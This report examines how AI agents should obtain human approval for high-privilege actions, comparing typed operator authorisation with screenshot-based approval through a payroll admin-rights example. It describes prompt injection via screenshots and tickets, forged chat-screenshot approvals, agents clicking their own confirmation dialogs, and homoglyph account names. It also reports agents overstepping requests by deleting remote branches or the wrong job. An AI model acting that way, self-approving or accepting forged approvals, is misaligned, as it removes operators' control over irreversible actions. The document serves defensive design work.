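# Human confirmation of high-privilege AI agent actions: typed operator authorisation and image-based approval

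## How an agent asks for permission, and where a picture can enter

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or a computer screen, while an ordinary chatbot only produces text. Agents now in commercial use run commands on a computer, edit program code, send email and browse the web. Most of what they do is harmless or easy to undo. For the rest, many designs include a confirmation step, where the agent must stop until a person approves or refuses a stated action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production and found that 15 ask a person to approve operations while the agent is running.

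The form the approval should take is much less settled. A person can type it, click a button, or glance at a screenshot and say yes, but these are not equally good evidence that the person agreed to what the agent then did. The approval must come from the operator, the person or organisation entitled to authorise the agent's actions. Vendors' documents mostly say "user" because the person who types a request to a personal assistant is usually also entitled to authorise it. In a company, the person typing the request often lacks that authority.

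An action is high-privilege if it uses special access or is hard to undo, such as granting admin rights, paying money or deleting records. Vendors draw the line in different places. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. OpenAI's guide for developers of agents that operate a computer makes finer distinctions. The user must personally complete the last step of a password change. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, changes account permissions or confirms a financial transaction, but permission given at the start is enough for uploading or renaming files. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts actions by risk: reading needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and transactions, deletions and outside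 communications need stricter review. AWS adds that fixed rules should determine the final risk level, since hostile text that misleads the agent could also mislead a language model used to judge the risk.

Suppose a company runs an IT-support agent, and a help-desk ticket asks it to give the account j.ortiz admin rights on the payroll system for four hours. Under any of the three schemes, the agent has to stop before granting them, and the payroll manager is the person entitled to approve the request. Granting or removing the rights takes a second, but what someone does with them in between, such as reading every salary or redirecting a payment, may be irreversible.

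### From proposal to log

For the j.ortiz request, a complete confirmation step has six stages.

1. Proposal. The agent submits what it wants to do, ideally as an action record: a structured description of the exact action with its target, values and time limit. Here that is the admin role, on payroll, for j.ortiz, for four hours.
2. Display. Software puts the proposal in front of the payroll manager.
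3. Decision. The manager approves, refuses, or lets the request lapse.
4. Check. Software tests whether the approval is genuine, is still in date, and covers the action now waiting to run.
5. Execution. The payroll system grants the rights, and withdraws them four hours later.
6. Log. A lasting entry records who decided, when, and what ran.

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a concrete version for agents that work by writing small programs. When a program calls a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval, the system records the call and its arguments and halts before the tool runs. If a person approves the call, the system reruns the program from the start, takes the results of completed calls from a stored log, and lets the approved call run. The toolkit described in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* also pauses the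 run and later resumes it from the saved state.

Cloudflare's system can pause a task for months while it waits for approval, though its worked example times out after seven days. If nobody answers, AWS recommends passing the request to someone else or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation. AWS also recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, and the times of the notification and the response. The gap between those two times is the longest the reviewer could have spent looking at the request.

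### Prompt injection

The confirmation step needs care because people other than the operator can put text in front of the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email, a file attached to a ticket, or anything visible on a screen, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its operator. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for agents that browse by screenshot. At each step the model picks its next action based on its instructions, the history and the current screenshot, so an attacker who alters only the screenshot can change the action. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls such systems "inherently confusable" and says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the IT-support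 agent, that means handing out admin rights. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre's experts also warned that defenders may never fully mitigate the weakness and should concentrate on limiting the damage. A confirmation step is one way to do this, provided the planted text cannot also supply the approval.

### Three ways in for a picture

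The most obvious picture is one that the approver sees. A screen agent reads screenshots and acts by clicking and typing. In the loop described in OpenAI's computer-use guide, the application sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a list of actions, and the application carries them out and sends back a new screenshot. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model selects a search box with a left click at the point 405, 157. An approver couldn't judge that click without seeing the screen. If the IT-support agent is about to click a "Grant" button in the payroll system, its proposal is also just a pair of coordinates, so a designer will naturally want to send the payroll manager a screenshot showing the account name, the role and the button.

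It is hard to tell how often deployed systems show approvers screenshots. Wang and colleagues sorted what approvers see into bare "allow this action?" prompts, raw commands, commands with a note on the risk, before-and-after comparisons of files, plans, and summaries that expand into detail. They have no category for screenshots, but many of the systems in their sample are coding agents, which naturally show text, so the absence is weak evidence about screen agents.

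A picture can also go to the agent as proof that someone has already approved the action. For example, the ticket about j.ortiz might include a screenshot of a chat in which the payroll manager appears to approve the access. If the agent accepts the screenshot, it replaces the system's own display and decision stages. OpenAI's guidance rules this out as part of a wider rule about which inputs carry authority.

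In the remaining case, the agent operates the approval control itself. Suppose the payroll software opens a box that reads "Give j.ortiz administrator rights?" with the buttons Cancel and Confirm. The box is meant to obtain a person's decision, but a screen agent working in the same window receives it as another image with a button in it, and can click Confirm itself. The agent may do this without malfunctioning. OpenAI lets an agent accept other companies' "are you sure?" warnings when the user's opening request explicitly allowed it. That is reasonable for a warning of little consequence, but with the payroll box the agent would be approving its own request. Preventing this requires a trusted path, a channel between the person and the system in which the agent can neither display anything nor respond.

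In this report, "image pass-through" means forwarding a picture from the agent's surroundings as the basis of an approval without checking its content or origin. The literature has no settled definition. An agent does this when it captures its own screen and sends the capture to the payroll manager, if nothing compares the picture with the action record. It also does this when it accepts the chat screenshot without checking it. The term excludes a screenshot that separate software captures and compares with the record, and a picture that merely illustrates a text description on which the approval rests. It also excludes the agent's click on the payroll box, because no picture is sent to anyone as evidence. The fault in that case is that the agent can reach the button.

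### Four questions in one approval

In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais considers an agent that is about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. A fingerprint or face that matches an employee's stored sample does not show that the employee was there at that moment, and even the employee's presence does not show a decision to send this file to this recipient. Gervais heads a technology company and offers opinion without measurements, but the argument is logical and does not need them. An approval has to establish four separate facts: who decided, what that person saw, what they agreed to, and what the system then executed.

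Identity is the question people most readily assume they have settled. Gervais points out that WebAuthn, the web standard for signing in with a security key or a fingerprint, distinguishes between a touch on the device and a check on who is touching it. The touch alone shows only that somebody touched the device. Software can also lose the approver's identity for more mundane reasons. In Cloudflare's sample approval screen, the Approve button sends the fixed word "admin" as the approver's name. If a developer copied the sample and forgot to replace that word, the log would list "admin" as the approver every time, whoever had clicked.

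In the same sample, the code sets the amount in the approval card's heading to zero, with a comment that the real figure would come from elsewhere, while the description underneath gives the true amount. This is only a placeholder in a tutorial, but it shows that the figure on the card and the figure in the transaction can be set separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval screens, recommends showing the actual tool, item and recipient as monitoring software recorded them, never the agent's paraphrase, with the user's original restriction beside them, word for word. The payroll manager would then read "j.ortiz, admin, payroll, four hours" instead of "the access requested in the ticket".

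People usually agree to something vaguer than what the agent does next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that stands in for the human approver in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one logged incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent ran a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and it let 17% of them through, about nine cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but accepted "approval-shaped evidence" without establishing that the approval covered the action. Nine cases is a small sample, and the checker was a machine, but a human reading the chat screenshot could make the same mistake,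 because "Fine, sort Ortiz out" looks like an approval but doesn't mention admin rights or four hours.

The system can also execute something nobody agreed to simply because time has passed. One of OpenAI's code samples checks a permitted click again just before making it, because the page may have changed since approval. If the payroll system re-sorts its list of accounts while the manager is reading, the same coordinates may point to someone else's account. The agent can also pick the wrong target. In another incident that Anthropic reports, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The same error could happen at a company with both a j.ortiz and a j.ortiz2. The time limit is also part of the approved action, so if j.ortiz still has admin rights in the fifth hour, the system has done something the manager never approved.

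A picture answers fewer of these questions than it seems to. A screenshot of the payroll screen can at best show what the approver saw. The chat screenshot, if genuine, gives some evidence of who decided and a rough idea of what they agreed to. Neither can show what the system executed, because both are taken before the system acts.

Designers can respond to this in four ways, which they can combine. The first is full typed authorisation, in which the operator names the action and its target in readable text, rather than typing only "yes", which one of OpenAI's samples accepts. The second is image-based approval, in which the operator decides from a picture, especially a screenshot of what the agent is about to act on. The third puts binding ahead of the form of the approval. Binding is a technical link that makes an approval valid only for the exact action the person approved. The fourth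 is to ask people less often and rely more on fixed limits and automated checks. For example, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

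## The case for authorisation typed by the operator

An agent's model receives the company's standing rules, the user's request, the ticket about j.ortiz and the latest screenshot through the same input, so its developer has to decide which of them are instructions and which are only material to work on. OpenAI decided this in favour of text in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how it wants its models to behave, and the case for typed authorisation starts from that decision.

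### Which inputs can give orders

In the April 2025 version of the Spec, every message has a role that identifies its source: OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model itself, or a tool such as a web browser. OpenAI's instructions outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's. Only unquoted plain text in messages from these three supplies "candidate instructions", which the model must discard if they conflict with a higher-ranking instruction or if a later message of the same rank replaces them. Everything else has no authority by default, including images, attached files, quoted text, tool output and the model's own earlier messages, so the model should treat any instructions found there as information.

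In the ticket with the screenshot of a chat, the payroll manager appears to write "Fine, sort Ortiz out". Under this rule, the agent treats the screenshot only as evidence that a picture with those words exists, whether or not the screenshot is genuine. Much of the rule's appeal is that the agent doesn't have to detect forgeries, which it might do badly.

As an exception, plain text from someone with authority can delegate some of that authority to a source that has none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer pastes in a customer's preferences as quoted text and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences include a particular closing phrase and whatever shipping discounts the customer wants. In the correct reply, the model uses the phrase but refuses free shipping.

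An image can receive authority in the same way. If the payroll manager writes "give the accounts in the attached screenshot read access to payroll", the screenshot supplies the account names. A line in it asking for admin rights would still have no force, because the manager's sentence didn't cover it. But the manager has vouched for a screenshot they may not have read closely, and an extra account name in it would get through. For high-privilege actions, supporters of typed authorisation should therefore disallow this exception and require the sentence itself to name the action and the target.

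OpenAI has since loosened the rule for some sources. The April text required delegation to be explicit, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 omits that word from the corresponding rule and also lets users delegate authority to tool outputs implicitly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this applies where it matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The standard case is a coding agent that finds a file of project instructions in its working folder. A user who asks for a new feature presumably wants the agent to follow that file. The agent should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. An instruction involving admin rights on a payroll system belongs in the last group. Images and quoted text still had no authority by default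 in the October text.

The latest revision of the Spec, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates to 29 October 2026, reorganises it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision also updates the ranking of instructions, clarifies the guidance on authorisation and adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged", so images probably remain at the bottom.

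One change in that revision affects high-privilege actions. The duty to control side effects, which in the 2025 text include expanding permissions, is now a default that a user can explicitly switch off, whereas previously nobody in the conversation could override it. thezvi regrets the change but reports an AI model's view that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Even so, who typed an instruction matters more if one sentence can relax the model's caution.

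The 2025 text also contains a case very close to that of j.ortiz. A user tells the assistant to follow the IT department's new security procedures on the company wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts admin access. Although the user explicitly delegated authority to the page, OpenAI still wants the assistant to stop, name the suspicious steps and ask whether the user really wants them. So a general delegation isn't enough for a grant of admin rights. The person has to approve that grant specifically, and typed authorisation makes this a fixed requirement.

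### The constitution, and an operator who isn't there

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for Claude models, leads to the same conclusion about the chat screenshot. Claude acts for its "principals", which are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Anthropic's models, and the users of those products. Instructions inside a shared document or a tool result are information for Claude to take into account.

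By the same reasoning, a second-hand approval is only a report. Suppose a help-desk worker types "the payroll manager has approved this". The worker is a user and may give the agent instructions, but that sentence describes someone else's decision. The same applies if a second AI agent says it obtained the manager's approval. In either case, the agent should ask the manager before granting the rights.

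Anthropic uses "operator" more narrowly than usual, to mean the business that builds the product. This operator usually writes its instructions in advance and isn't present when the agent stops to ask for approval. A live approval therefore has to come from a user, or from an approver the operator named beforehand. For payroll, the operator might write, "Grant admin rights only when the payroll manager authorises it on the approval page."

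Neither company's ranking of messages corresponds to authority inside an organisation. The help-desk worker's plain text ranks as a user's instruction, and the model has no basis of its own for ranking it below the payroll manager's. If a designer relied on message roles alone, anyone with access to the chat could authorise anything the developer hadn't forbidden.

Anthropic's general reasoning about rules also supports a fixed procedure. The company mostly prefers to cultivate good judgement in Claude over giving it strict rules, but makes an exception where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A request for payroll admin rights in a ticket that anybody could have written meets all three conditions. Anthropic also warns that rules fail in unforeseen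 situations. If the payroll manager is on holiday the night before payday, a strict rule blocks a legitimate repair, so the standing instruction should also name a deputy.

### The procedure, applied to j.ortiz

Typed authorisation can run as follows. The time limits are illustrative.

1. The agent submits an action record with five fields: grant, admin role, payroll system, account j.ortiz, four hours. It then stops.
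2. Software outside the model looks up who may approve changes to payroll. It takes the name from the company's own list, never from the ticket, and notifies that person.
3. The payroll manager signs in to an approval page, which shows the request as text above an empty box.
4. The manager types "grant admin on payroll to j.ortiz for 4 hours".
5. Ordinary software with fixed rules splits the sentence into its parts and compares each part with the record. It can accept "240 minutes" for "4 hours", because that conversion is exact. It can't accept "Ortiz" for "j.ortiz", because that would be a guess.
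6. If every part matches, the software releases one grant, which the agent must use within ten minutes. The payroll system withdraws the rights four hours after granting them.
7. The software logs the sentence, the record, the result and the times.

Any other outcome is a refusal. The agent may learn the reason and submit a new proposal, but it can't edit what the manager wrote.

| What the manager does | What is waiting to run | Result |
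|---|---|---|
| Types "grant admin on payroll to j.ortiz for 4 hours" | The same action | The grant runs |
| Types the same sentence | Admin for j.ortiz2 | Refused: wrong account |
| Types "grant admin on payroll to j.ortiz" | Admin for j.ortiz, four hours | Refused: no duration |
| Types "yes" or "fine, sort Ortiz out" | Admin for j.ortiz, four hours | Refused: no action or account |
| Types nothing for 30 minutes | Admin for j.ortiz, four hours | The request lapses |
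| Types the full sentence, but the agent acts an hour later | Admin for j.ortiz, four hours | Refused: the approval has expired |

Simple software has to make the comparison in step 5, for the same reason that AWS wants fixed rules to set the risk level. A language model might also accept "sort Ortiz out" as close enough.

OpenAI recommends something similar for an agent's whole task. The 2025 Spec calls for a record with fields for the permitted tools, any constraints on them, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost, so that the surrounding platform can enforce and audit what the agent may do. Every record must include a time after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new record. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant asks the user to confirm a written list that includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit. The record also has a free-text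 field for additional details, but simple software can't check an action against free text, so a condition that matters for a high-privilege action should have its own field.

In the second row of the table, the manager would type "j.ortiz" against a record for j.ortiz2 only if they already knew which account they meant. If they copy "j.ortiz2" from the approval page instead, the text matches and the wrong person gets the rights. The comparison is most useful when the two versions come from different sources. Data-entry offices used to have two clerks type the same form separately so that a computer could find the differences, and the method would have been useless if the second clerk had copied from the first.

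A designer can get closer to that by showing the manager the role and the system but not the account name, which the manager would then have to find in the staff directory or their own records. This takes longer and produces more honest mistakes, and it would be absurd for a routine request. For admin rights on payroll, though, spending a minute looking up an account name seems reasonable. A manager who doesn't independently know which account should get the rights probably shouldn't be approving the request yet.

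### What text offers

Software can compare two pieces of text exactly, but comparing screenshots is less reliable. Screenshots of the same payroll screen may differ because one window was wider, and screenshots of different accounts may differ by only one character in a small font. Comparing a screenshot with the action record also requires converting the image to text, which can introduce errors.

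Text records are also easier to search and protect than screenshots. An auditor who wants every grant of payroll admin rights since January can search the log for those words and read the answers in order. With screenshots, the auditor would have to open each one or trust software to read them. A screenshot also holds more information than the manager's 45-character sentence. If it shows a payroll screen, it may include other people's salaries, so a log of screenshots would be another sensitive database for the company to protect.

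A blind payroll manager can use a screen reader, software that speaks the text on a screen, to hear the record and then the typed sentence. The software can't read out a screenshot unless somebody writes a description of it. If the agent writes the description, the manager is again approving the agent's paraphrase.

All of these advantages come from having the request in text, so a design with a button can have them too. The approval page could show the same record with an Approve button and log it next to the manager's name. The log would be just as searchable, and the screen reader would work just as well. Typing has the further advantage that the manager states what is being approved instead of accepting someone else's description, so the approval still has a meaning if the page was wrong.

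### Products that already ask for typing

Some software already requires human users to type a confirmation before it carries out certain actions. GitHub, the code-hosting service, makes an owner type a repository's name before deleting it. The web console for Amazon's S3 storage service requires the name of a storage container before deleting it, and the words "permanently delete" before emptying it. Terraform, a tool for setting up and dismantling cloud systems, shows its plan and by default proceeds only if the user types "yes".

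Typing a container's name is a better safeguard against deleting the wrong one than typing a fixed phrase. A person who has opened the wrong container will type "permanently delete" just as readily, but someone who believes they are deleting the test copy may notice the mistake if they have to type the name of the live one. This favours having the operator type the account name when authorising an agent's action, and it suggests that a typed "yes" is hardly better than a click.

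The precedent is imperfect because the person confirming an action in these products has usually started it and knows roughly what they want. The payroll manager is responding to a proposal that an agent made from a ticket somebody else wrote. This makes it harder for the manager to enter the details independently, but it also makes a mismatch more likely and more important to catch. The GitHub and S3 prompts also don't require a duration, since deletion doesn't have one.

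General guidelines don't require typing. Under the World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines, websites should let people reverse, check or confirm a legal or financial submission, but the guidelines don't specify the form of confirmation. Newer products for agents also use other methods. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino-language edition of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in November 2026 to let an agent make purchases. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with Face ID or Touch ID.

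The Wallet is a good argument against typed authorisation for ordinary purchases. A face or fingerprint is better evidence than typing of who approved an action, and typing out a shopping basket is tedious. The user also keeps the card's protection for qualifying disputes, so they may be able to recover the money from a mistaken purchase. The argument is much weaker for payroll admin rights, because the disclosure of a salary file can't be reversed once someone has read it.

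### Pasting and look-alike text

The payroll manager can defeat the procedure by copying the request from the page and pasting it into the box. The text will match even if the manager hasn't read it. In a related example in OpenAI's Spec, a user pastes an article on productivity into a message without quotation marks, and the article's last line asks the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. That line appears as unquoted plain text from the user, but OpenAI wants the assistant to work out where the pasted passage begins and ends, treat it as quoted, and ask before doing anything with serious consequences. So even under the rule that favours text, authorisation depends on whether the person meant the words, and the format is only a rough guide to that.

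A designer can disable pasting in the box, though this will obstruct some people who rely on dictation or other assistive software. Leaving the account name off the page has much the same effect, since there is nothing to copy. Experiments are needed to test whether typing makes people more attentive, but typing by hand also has one benefit that doesn't depend on attention.

Some letters in other alphabets look identical to Latin ones on a screen. An attacker could use one to create an account whose name looks exactly like j.ortiz to the manager, but which the payroll system treats as a different account. The manager couldn't see the difference in a picture or in text, even by reading carefully. If the manager types the name on an ordinary keyboard, it won't match the record, which contains the look-alike letter, and the software will refuse the grant. If the manager pastes the name, the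 look-alike letter is copied with it and the grant goes ahead.

Typing doesn't help with every lookalike name. The digit 1 and the lowercase letter l are both on the keyboard, and a manager who mistakes one for the other may type the wrong one. To reduce the risk, the company can use the Unicode Consortium's table of confusable characters to refuse account names that mix alphabets. It can also have the approval page show the staff member's full name and department from the directory.

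### Impostors

Anyone can type "I approve". Typed text doesn't show a face or handwriting, so a message in a shared chat that claims to come from the payroll manager is about as reliable as a screenshot of one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. A competent attacker will write what a busy payroll manager would write, not "ignore your previous instructions", and the agent can't tell the difference by reading more carefully.

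Message roles don't solve this, because the application assigns the role to each message and the model can't verify it. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users, but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". In applications that other companies build, the model can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer. An IT-support system that put the text of each ticket into a user message would therefore give the ticket's author a user's authority without anyone deciding that it should.

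The system should therefore take the operator's identity from the sign-in and ignore any claim to it in the text. In the procedure above, the sentence counts only if it arrives through the approval page from the payroll manager's own session, not if it arrives in an email, a chat or a ticket. An attacker who has taken over the manager's account can also type the sentence, so in that case typed authorisation gives no protection beyond that of the sign-in. Requiring a second approver would help, but it would help just as much if both approvers clicked buttons instead of typing.

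### Text that the agent writes

A screen agent that can click Confirm in the payroll software can also fill in a text box in the same window. The exact comparison does not stop it, because the agent wrote the action record and so has the details the sentence must contain. An agent forging an approval would probably pass the check more reliably than an honest manager, because managers make typing errors.

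Under the Model Spec, the model's own messages have no authority, so an agent that followed the Spec wouldn't count its own words as an approval. But the approval page receives 45 characters from a signed-in session and can't verify whether the operator or the agent typed them. Typed authorisation is therefore no safer than clicking unless it uses a trusted path, such as a separate device that the agent can't reach.

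### Training is not enforcement

OpenAI trains its models to respect the ranking of messages, which makes them more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. The company admitted in both 2025 versions of the Spec that its production models didn't yet fully reflect the document, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the same admission about the October 2026 revision. OpenAI tests compliance with short conversations, each aimed at one clause of the Spec and graded against a short rubric. This is a sensible way to measure how reliably models tend to comply, but an attacker only needs to find cases where they don't.

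Outside evidence also supports this. In *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap*, Vaughan (2026) describes a test that McCauley, Kan and Martin published in July 2026. It measures whether models rank system instructions above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, as they are supposed to. By Vaughan's account, they fall well short. His article is on a personal blog about coding agents, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

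The typed procedure doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Even a model completely deceived by planted text can only submit a record and wait, because software it doesn't control makes the comparison and releases the grant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly advises that application code should check every tool call against what the signed-in user may authorise, and that human approval should stay mandatory for payments, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. This advice holds even though GPT-5.6 resisted direct prompt injection better in the same tests.

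This reply works, but it weakens the argument that opened the case. Once separate software enforces the decision, the model's ranking of text above images no longer determines whether j.ortiz gets the rights. A click on the same protected page would reach the software just as directly, without passing through the model. The Model Spec is good evidence that an agent shouldn't accept a screenshot as an order, but much weaker evidence that a manager should type rather than press a button. Typing is useful because the manager states independently which account gets which rights and for how long, so the software can catch an error that the manager would have accepted on the page. This is probably worth 45 keystrokes when admin rights are granted a few times a month, but if an agent asked forty times a day, the manager would soon start pasting the authorisation instead of typing it.

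## The case for approval by image

When an agent calls a tool directly, the action record and the action are nearly identical. The payroll system receives the account, the role and the duration as separate values and grants exactly those. A screen agent sends a click at a position, and the effect depends on what the payroll software displays there. The action record is only a description of the click, written by the model that chose it. Typed authorisation is weakest here because the software compares the manager's sentence with that description, not with the screen.

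### A click and its description

The screen agents that Du and colleagues studied take each step in two stages. The model first describes the action in ordinary language, such as "click Grant for j.ortiz", and then matches those words to something on the screen. A text summary comes from the first stage, so it can't reveal a mistake in the second.

Suppose the payroll system lists j.ortiz directly above j.ortiz2 and the agent picks the lower row. Its record still names j.ortiz. The payroll manager looks up the account and types the full sentence, and the software finds that every part matches. The click then gives the rights to j.ortiz2. A screenshot with the click position marked would have shown the manager a mark on the wrong row.

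Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, point out that access rules written for named tools and their arguments can't evaluate a click given only as coordinates. They also consider it circular for an agent to check its own clicks, because the check depends on the same reading of the screen. A summary that the agent writes for an approver depends on that reading too. The paper cites a benchmark in which 56.7% of screen agents' actions missed their target. The models tested were older, and today's rate is probably much lower, but even a rare miss matters when the button grants admin rights.

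Their experiments tested two automated checkers, one that looked at a small piece of the screenshot around the click and one that read the agent's stated reasoning. The test used 260 real screenshots from 26 professional programs, with one correct click and three simulated wrong ones per screenshot. The image checker caught 83% of the wrong clicks and passed 89% of the correct ones. The text checker judged the target poorly, giving the wrong answer on 24% of correct clicks. Using it only as an additional reason to block raised the share of wrong clicks caught to 87%, without blocking any more of the correct ones.

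The results reversed in 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", which look the same whether the use is harmless or dangerous. The image checker caught none of the dangerous uses and the text checker caught all of them. The text checker's result overstates how well text checking works, since the reasoning in these scenarios stated the danger openly, and an agent misled by planted text would probably give an innocent reason. The image checker's failure is also weak evidence about full screenshots, because the checker saw little more than the button, while a person looking at the whole window could read the recipient's name above it.

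### What the rest of the window shows

The action record for j.ortiz has five fields, but the form in the payroll software may have fifteen. The form's expiry date might be blank, although the record lists four hours. Somebody might have left a box ticked that extends the rights to a subsidiary's payroll. A banner may warn that j.ortiz is leaving the company on Friday, or a heading may show that the agent has opened the live system when the ticket was about the test system.

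A designer could add any of these to the text record, but only after thinking of it. The best argument for pictures is that a screenshot includes them even if nobody predicted they would matter. The manager knows the payroll screen and may notice that something looks wrong before working out what it is.

Separate software could instead read the form's fields directly and send them to the manager as text. This is better than a screenshot when the payroll program exposes its fields, because software can then compare each value with the record. But some old programs, and programs running on a remote desktop, expose only pixels to outside software.

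Documents are a stronger example. *FIDO Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (Lindemann and Leddy, 2020) includes among the uses of transaction confirmation authorising a service to sign a contract that the request identifies by its hash, a short code computed from the file. The hash identifies the contract exactly, but a person cannot tell from it what the contract says. A person asked to approve the signature should see the pages, because even the contract's full text, copied out of the file, may lose the line through a deleted clause, the blank space where somebody could later write a figure, or the position of the signature above or below a schedule of extra terms.

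A screenshot shows only the visible part of the window, so the blank expiry field might be further down the form. It also shows the button's label but not what the button does.

### Two standards that allowed pictures

The Universal Authentication Framework (UAF), an existing authentication standard, lets a server show people a picture of what they are approving. It was developed by the FIDO Alliance (2020), an industry group that works on replacements for passwords. The server, such as a bank's, sends the transaction to the customer's authenticator, the device or software that holds the customer's signing key. The content can be plain text of up to 200 characters or a PNG image. If the customer confirms, the authenticator signs a response containing a hash of the content, which the server checks.

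The first version of the WebAuthn sign-in standard, finalised in March 2019, included two optional extensions for the same purpose, one for text and one for images. The W3C, which publishes the standard, said it allowed images because some authenticators had no software for drawing letters and because images could have a richer appearance. With the image extension, an authenticator could add information below the image but couldn't alter it, and had to return a hash of what it had displayed. With the text extension, it could insert line breaks.

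Sending a transaction as an image lets the server control the lettering and layout. A UAF authenticator that receives text must replace any character it doesn't recognise with a default one, so two payees with names in an unsupported alphabet could become indistinguishable. UAF doesn't guarantee that every device shows the same thing, however, because the server finds out what each type of authenticator can display and supplies the same transaction in several formats and image sizes.

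The two standards fared differently. Mobile and smartwatch apps were using UAF's version in 2020, according to Lindemann and Leddy, who were still asking for browser support. At least one supplier of sign-in software, Nevis, still offers it, but its *Transaction confirmation* describes messages in plain text.

The two WebAuthn extensions saw little adoption. In March 2020, Jones (2020) urged the working group to delete every first-version extension that no released browser had implemented. The second version, finalised in April 2021, omitted both. Rusnak (2021) objected that security keys with their own displays already existed and that the extensions suited them perfectly. Lundberg (2021) explained that the browser has to support an extension too, and that representatives of the major browsers had no plans to do so. Waite (2021) added that the original definitions remained valid, though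 they didn't work in practice.

Lindemann (2024), in *Revised txAuthSimple extension*, proposed bringing back the text version and letting the browser display it. He argued that browsers could by then show payment details for approval but had no equivalent for other transactions, such as sharing health data. Granting admin rights would also lack an equivalent. The index of interfaces in the third version of W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) lists neither the text extension nor the image one. There is still demand for a protected display, however. In an undated paper, GBIC, which represents the German banking industry, asks for authenticators that receive the full transaction data and show it to the user.

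Browser makers declined to support text as well as images, so this history isn't evidence against images in particular. It also offers little support for them, since the proposal to revive the idea covered only text. The image extension is therefore more a precedent for the design of image-based approval than for its use.

### Rendered and captured images

In both standards, the party that will carry out the transaction supplies the picture. A bank's server already holds the amount and the payee and prepares a picture of them. This is a rendered image, which trusted software draws from the action record, rather than a captured image, which copies whatever was on the agent's screen.

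For the j.ortiz request, the approval software would lay out the five fields of the record in a rendered image. If somebody later disputed the image, the software could draw it again from the same record and compare the two. Nobody can check a captured image this way, because any part of it may have come from the payroll program, a web page or the writer of the ticket. A captured image can also be forged or misread.

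The standards therefore support rendered images but not captured ones. This is awkward for supporters of image-based approval, because a rendered image contains only what is in the record. It would show "j.ortiz" and "four hours" even if the agent were about to click the row for j.ortiz2 on a form with no expiry date. The manager would need a captured image to see those errors.

Documents largely avoid the problem because the file awaiting signature is itself the record, or the main part of it. Trusted software can render the pages from that file, so the approver also sees the layout.

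Even a rendered image is only as reliable as the component that displays it. In UAF, that component may be the authenticator itself or privileged software on the phone, and Lindemann and Leddy rate hardware-protected displays higher. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes such a display, designed to give a trustworthy answer even if an attacker has compromised the phone's operating system. The FIDO Alliance defined a format for using it with UAF. A change to Android's code, preserved in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, marked the feature as obsolete because phone makers found it costly to maintain and few app developers used it. A later change, also preserved by OmniROM, reversed this as an "inadvertent partial deprecation", so the feature's future is unclear.

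### Speed, language and sight

A manager who uses the payroll system every day can probably take in a familiar screen at a glance. Looking is quicker than typing 45 characters, but it may be no quicker than reading a five-field record and pressing a button. The device often affects speed more than the format does. Lindemann and Leddy count five steps in approval by phone: fetching the phone, unlocking it, tapping the notification, reading the transaction again, and approving or rejecting it. Only the reading step depends on whether the manager gets text or a picture.

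Phones also make screenshots harder to use. A 24-inch monitor is about 53 cm wide and a phone held upright about 7 cm, so letters 3 mm high on the monitor shrink to 0.4 mm on the phone. The manager has to zoom in and can then no longer see the whole window. Cropping the screenshot to the area around the button makes it legible but removes the context that justified sending it.

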